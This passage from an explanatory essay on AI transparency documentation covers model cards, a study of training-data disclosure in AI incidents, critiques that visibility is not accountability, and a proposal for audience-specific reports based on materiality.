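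Everyone in the experiment had a document when they wrote their email, so the experiment can't show how much documents improve decisions. Researchers at the Partnership on AI and elsewhere proposed a better test in *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021). People in one industry, such as health care, would do realistic tasks. Half would get an explanation of the AI, which could be a model card, and half would get none. The paper describes the plan but reports no results.

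### After an incident

People also need these documents when something has gone wrong. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) examined recent cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm or public concern involving AI. The study started with 135 incidents whose reports mentioned data and had 54 systems left after removing duplicates and unclear cases.

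The researchers couldn't identify the underlying model for 29 of these systems, including seven autonomous driving systems and five facial recognition products, so they couldn't look up the training data. For the other 25, they looked for ten kinds of information about data, using questions from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. They found an average of two of the ten per model, and none for nine models. No developer disclosed the licences for its data, and only Adobe, for its image model Firefly, addressed whether the data were copyrighted.

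One person did the search and didn't contact the companies, so the search may have missed some information. The database also overrepresents large companies, and many developers have since published training-data summaries for the EU. But a summary is useful only to someone who knows which model to look up. If the sepsis tool missed a case, the patient's family would first need the hospital to tell them which tool and version it had used.

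### Seeing is not the same as holding to account

Even a family that found the right document might be unable to do anything with it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, one of the inventors of the datasheet, argued in 2018 that people can see a system and still be unable to hold anyone to account for it.

Smith and colleagues draw on the arguments that a document captures a single moment while the system it describes keeps changing, and that disclosure can protect those in power. A company that publishes a lot of material may look open even if most people can't understand it and so are no better able to challenge the company. For example, a watchdog could use its official position to get the classified information it needed about the UK's benefits model, but claimants have only the public record.

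Although the criticism is a good argument against treating publication as the goal, it does little to support publishing less, since people can't challenge the use of a model they have never heard of. Smith and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify disclosing less. They want companies to keep their documentation and also present the information in forms that more people can find and understand.

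### Separate reports for separate decisions

Writing for readers who can act partly answers Ananny and Crawford. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue for this in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, saying that a company should begin with a reader and the decision that reader has to make. They draw on their experience of sustainability reporting, in which companies describe their effects on matters such as climate and human rights.

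Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that a single report can satisfy all its readers. Investors, for example, need to know about financial risks, while governments writing rules need to know how a technology affects society, and campaigners need to know how it affects people.

They borrow the idea of materiality to decide what goes into each report. A fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Results on technical tests may be material to a customer but matter little to an investor. Within each type of report, they want companies to cover standard topics, use the same methods every year and publish on a regular schedule. Readers could then compare companies, and each report could still be written for its main readers.

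Anthropic's threat intelligence report from September 2026, for example, describes misuse of its models that the company disrupted. One case involved a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments, security teams and other AI developers can use such cases to look for similar activity.

Both writers have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the organisation. They also offer no evidence that sustainability reports have changed what companies or investors do.

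Still, their test works well for the sepsis tool. The lack of testing outside city hospitals is material to the rural buyer, and the data agreements are material to the regulator. Writing several documents would mean more work for authors, but a form like the EU's, which marks who each fact is for, would limit that work.

More seriously, a company that chooses its own readers can avoid those with questions it doesn't want to answer. A developer worried about copyright lawsuits is unlikely to write a report for authors who want to know whether it used their books. Someone else has to decide that those readers should be informed, as EU legislators did when they required a public summary.

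Patients are harder to serve with transparency documents, because they may arrive by ambulance and have no say in which tool the hospital uses. A short notice could inform them, but they depend mainly on the buyer and the regulator, who can reject the tool or demand changes before patients need it.
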